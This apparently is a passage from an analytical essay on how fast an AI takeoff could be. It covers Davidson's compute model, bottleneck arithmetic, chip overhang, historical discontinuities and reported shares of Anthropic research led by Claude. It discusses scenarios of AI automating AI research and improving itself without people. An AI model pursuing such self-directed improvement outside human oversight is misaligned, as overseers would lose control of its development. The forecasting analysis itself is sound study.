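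In this model, subhuman AI shortens the rest of the takeoff from 12 years to five because it does some of the research. This undermines the argument that if subhuman AGI comes first, takeoff won't be fast. Takeoff still lasts years in most runs because the remaining distance is long. Anyone predicting a slow takeoff has to argue that this distance is very long or that subhuman AI doesn't help much with research.

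Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the mental work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, while the rest remained far from automated. AI could likewise do 20% of today's tasks by using its speed and memory, and still be far from doing the others. The uneven abilities of current models fit this possibility well.

The model is limited because it assumes that ability rises continuously with effective computing power, and it leaves out training data and delays between building an AI and using it. Its scale measures what AI could readily automate, so revenue is a poor guide to where we are on it. Davidson estimates that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to the world economy to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. By that standard, revenue of $108 billion corresponds to about 0.2%. But customers pay less than AI is worth to them, and many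 firms haven't adopted it for work it could already do, so the share that AI could readily automate might be many times higher.

### The last missing ability

A long subhuman stage could also end abruptly. Take a project that needs ten different abilities and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that gets nine of them right 99% of the time, and the tenth only 10% of the time, succeeds in

$$0.99^9 \times 0.10 \approx 9\%$$

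of its attempts. If developers raise the tenth ability to 99%, the AI succeeds about 90% of the time. With more than one weak ability, the early repairs hardly show:

| Abilities still at 10% | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% |
| Two | 1% |
| One | 9% |
| None | 90% |

Each repair multiplies the chance of success by almost ten, but someone waiting for useful results would notice little until the last one or two repairs. This late jump could happen in many industries at about the same time if the missing ability were one that most projects need, such as learning on the job.

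The arithmetic doesn't determine how long the last ability takes to improve, though. If the tenth ability improved at a constant rate over five years, the chance of success would climb almost linearly from 9% to 90%. The subhuman stage ends abruptly only if the last ability improves quickly, for example because somebody discovers how to train it.

People can also do the steps that an AI can't. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person ten days and an AI a tenth of a day. People alone need 100 days. The project takes 50.5 days when AI does five steps, 10.9 days when it does nine, and one day when it does all ten. Automating the first nine steps therefore speeds up the project by a factor of about nine, and automating the last speeds it up by a further factor of almost 11.

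Christiano doubts that this final jump would be so large. By then, waiting for the person takes up more than nine-tenths of the time, so a company would let the AI do the last step as soon as its work was tolerable. People would therefore be improving the output only modestly by the time they dropped out completely. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how horses disappeared from transport or people from top-level Go.

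Whether Christiano is right here depends partly on how easy it is to recognise a bad result. In the example, an AI working alone has a 9% chance of success in each one-day attempt, so it needs 11 days on average. If a computer can easily check the result, the AI alone is already about as fast as the AI with a human partner, and repairing the last ability cuts the average from 11 days to just over one. If nobody can tell a good result from a bad one for months, the 9% system is nearly useless without the human partner. The AI could then go very suddenly from needing that partner to not needing one, and this would happen in the open-ended work where AI is now weakest.

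### Chips that are already in place

When the last ability comes from better software, developers can install it on every chip that runs the earlier version. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy. Davidson gives an example in which AGI takes 10<sup>32</sup> operations to train over four months, in units that count better software as extra operations. The chips used for training can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. If each copy needs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a tenth of those chips can run about 100 million copies.

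Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now need two years, or 40,000 years of work in total, to double the quality of AI software, and that the next doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI exists. That doubling would take four million years of work, which 100 million copies of the AGI could finish in about two weeks if they never had to wait for experiments. The two million copies that Chan and colleagues estimated for a single developer would need two years, the same as researchers today. The size of the burst therefore depends heavily on how many copies the available chips can run.

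A long subhuman stage gives companies time and revenue to build up a large stock of chips. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic alone had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments by November 2026. With those chips already in place, a breakthrough would spread faster than it would have in 2015, when companies would have had to build the data centres first.

But the same spending makes a sudden increase in training less likely. Many of the takeoffs in Davidson's model that last under a year depend on quickly shifting the world's chips to the biggest training run, which developers can do only once. The long stage does leave more room for a sudden increase in the number of copies, though.

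Christiano himself would expect a hard takeoff if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started to. Years of postponed improvement could then happen all at once. A rule that banned using AI in AI research but let AI advance in other ways might therefore lengthen the subhuman stage and make its end more sudden.

### How long machines take to cross the human range

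Christiano predicted that on many tasks AI would move slowly through the range of human ability, from beginners to the best experts. AI Impacts (2020) collected histories of how long this had taken:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
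| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below an expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The human range is evidently wide on most of these tasks, and crossing it took far longer than a fast takeoff would. Even a small part of the range can take a long time to cross. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes how programs for detecting diabetic eye disease started just short of expert level and still took a decade to reach it. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs for classifying photographs took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

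The older histories are a poor guide to how long a crossing would take now, because small teams made much of the progress on slow computers. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 33 million-fold during the 50 years that chess took. If it quadrupled every year, the same growth would take 12.5 years. More recent crossings have also been quicker, such as the 14 months that AI took on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

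AI took decades to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, but a general system that was already superhuman at most tasks would only have to improve its weakest abilities. If those were just below the level of a competent adult, it wouldn't have to start from the level of a beginner. The histories of individual tasks are good evidence against AI going from hopeless to superhuman at a given task overnight, but they are weaker evidence about how long the last few tasks will take.

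### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 historical trends, such as the speed of travel, the range of weapons and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

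Ten large jumps in nearly 40 trends is more than one might expect if progress were nearly always smooth. But the researchers picked many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump there, so large jumps are probably much rarer across all technologies. A jump in one measure can also matter very little. For example, a gun with an extraordinary range may be too inaccurate to change a war.

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent. Christiano regards them as the biggest exception to the rule that a worse version of a technology comes first and has nearly as large an effect. The jump in explosive power had a clear physical reason, since splitting an atom releases millions of times more energy than burning one, and physicists knew about that energy before anyone built a bomb. Someone who expects a similar jump in AI should be able to give an equally good reason. The best candidates are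 an undiscovered simple core of intelligence and feedback from automated research, and researchers have begun to measure the feedback.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In its October IPO filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

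The research hasn't sped up nearly as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its work as significantly faster with AI but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. If that is right, Anthropic hadn't reached Christiano's point of doubled progress, even though AI wrote most of its code.

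The amount of code can grow faster than research results because the parts of research other than programming become the bottleneck. Researchers are also likely to produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing when people had to do it, such as extra charts and tests, and this code contributes less to the results.

The 26% figure is more relevant because it covers research as well as programming. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each part. Those ratings might be too generous, and the company had reasons to look impressive shortly before selling shares. The figure also measures who led the work rather than how fast it went, and Claude could lead a quarter of it without speeding it up overall if people spent the time they saved on checking.

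As a rough check, putting 26% into Davidson's formula gives an increase in research of between 1.35 and 2.5 times, which fits Anthropic's belief that it was moving less than twice as fast. However, the formula uses the share of tasks, which may not be the same as the share of work that Claude led.

Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next, which takes up much of a researcher's day. In an internal test described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude suggested the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its suggestions matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A match doesn't prove the suggestion was right, but if the rate kept rising, fewer decisions would have to wait for a person.

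These figures support Christiano on one point, which is that AI is taking over AI research gradually and in view of outsiders. Yudkowsky thought AI would do all of the research only after the end of the world. The figures don't show how gradual the rest of the takeover will be. In February the odds against Claude leading a given piece of work were about 99 to 1, and by August they were about 3 to 1. If they kept shifting at that rate, Claude would lead about 92% of the work by February 2027. If the remaining work is mostly choosing research directions and judging results that take months to come in, the share could stay well below that for years.

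Even a share of 100% wouldn't determine how fast the takeoff went. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme scenario Anthropic has published, AI improves itself without people and only computing power limits the speed. Even then, experiments and new chips would take time.
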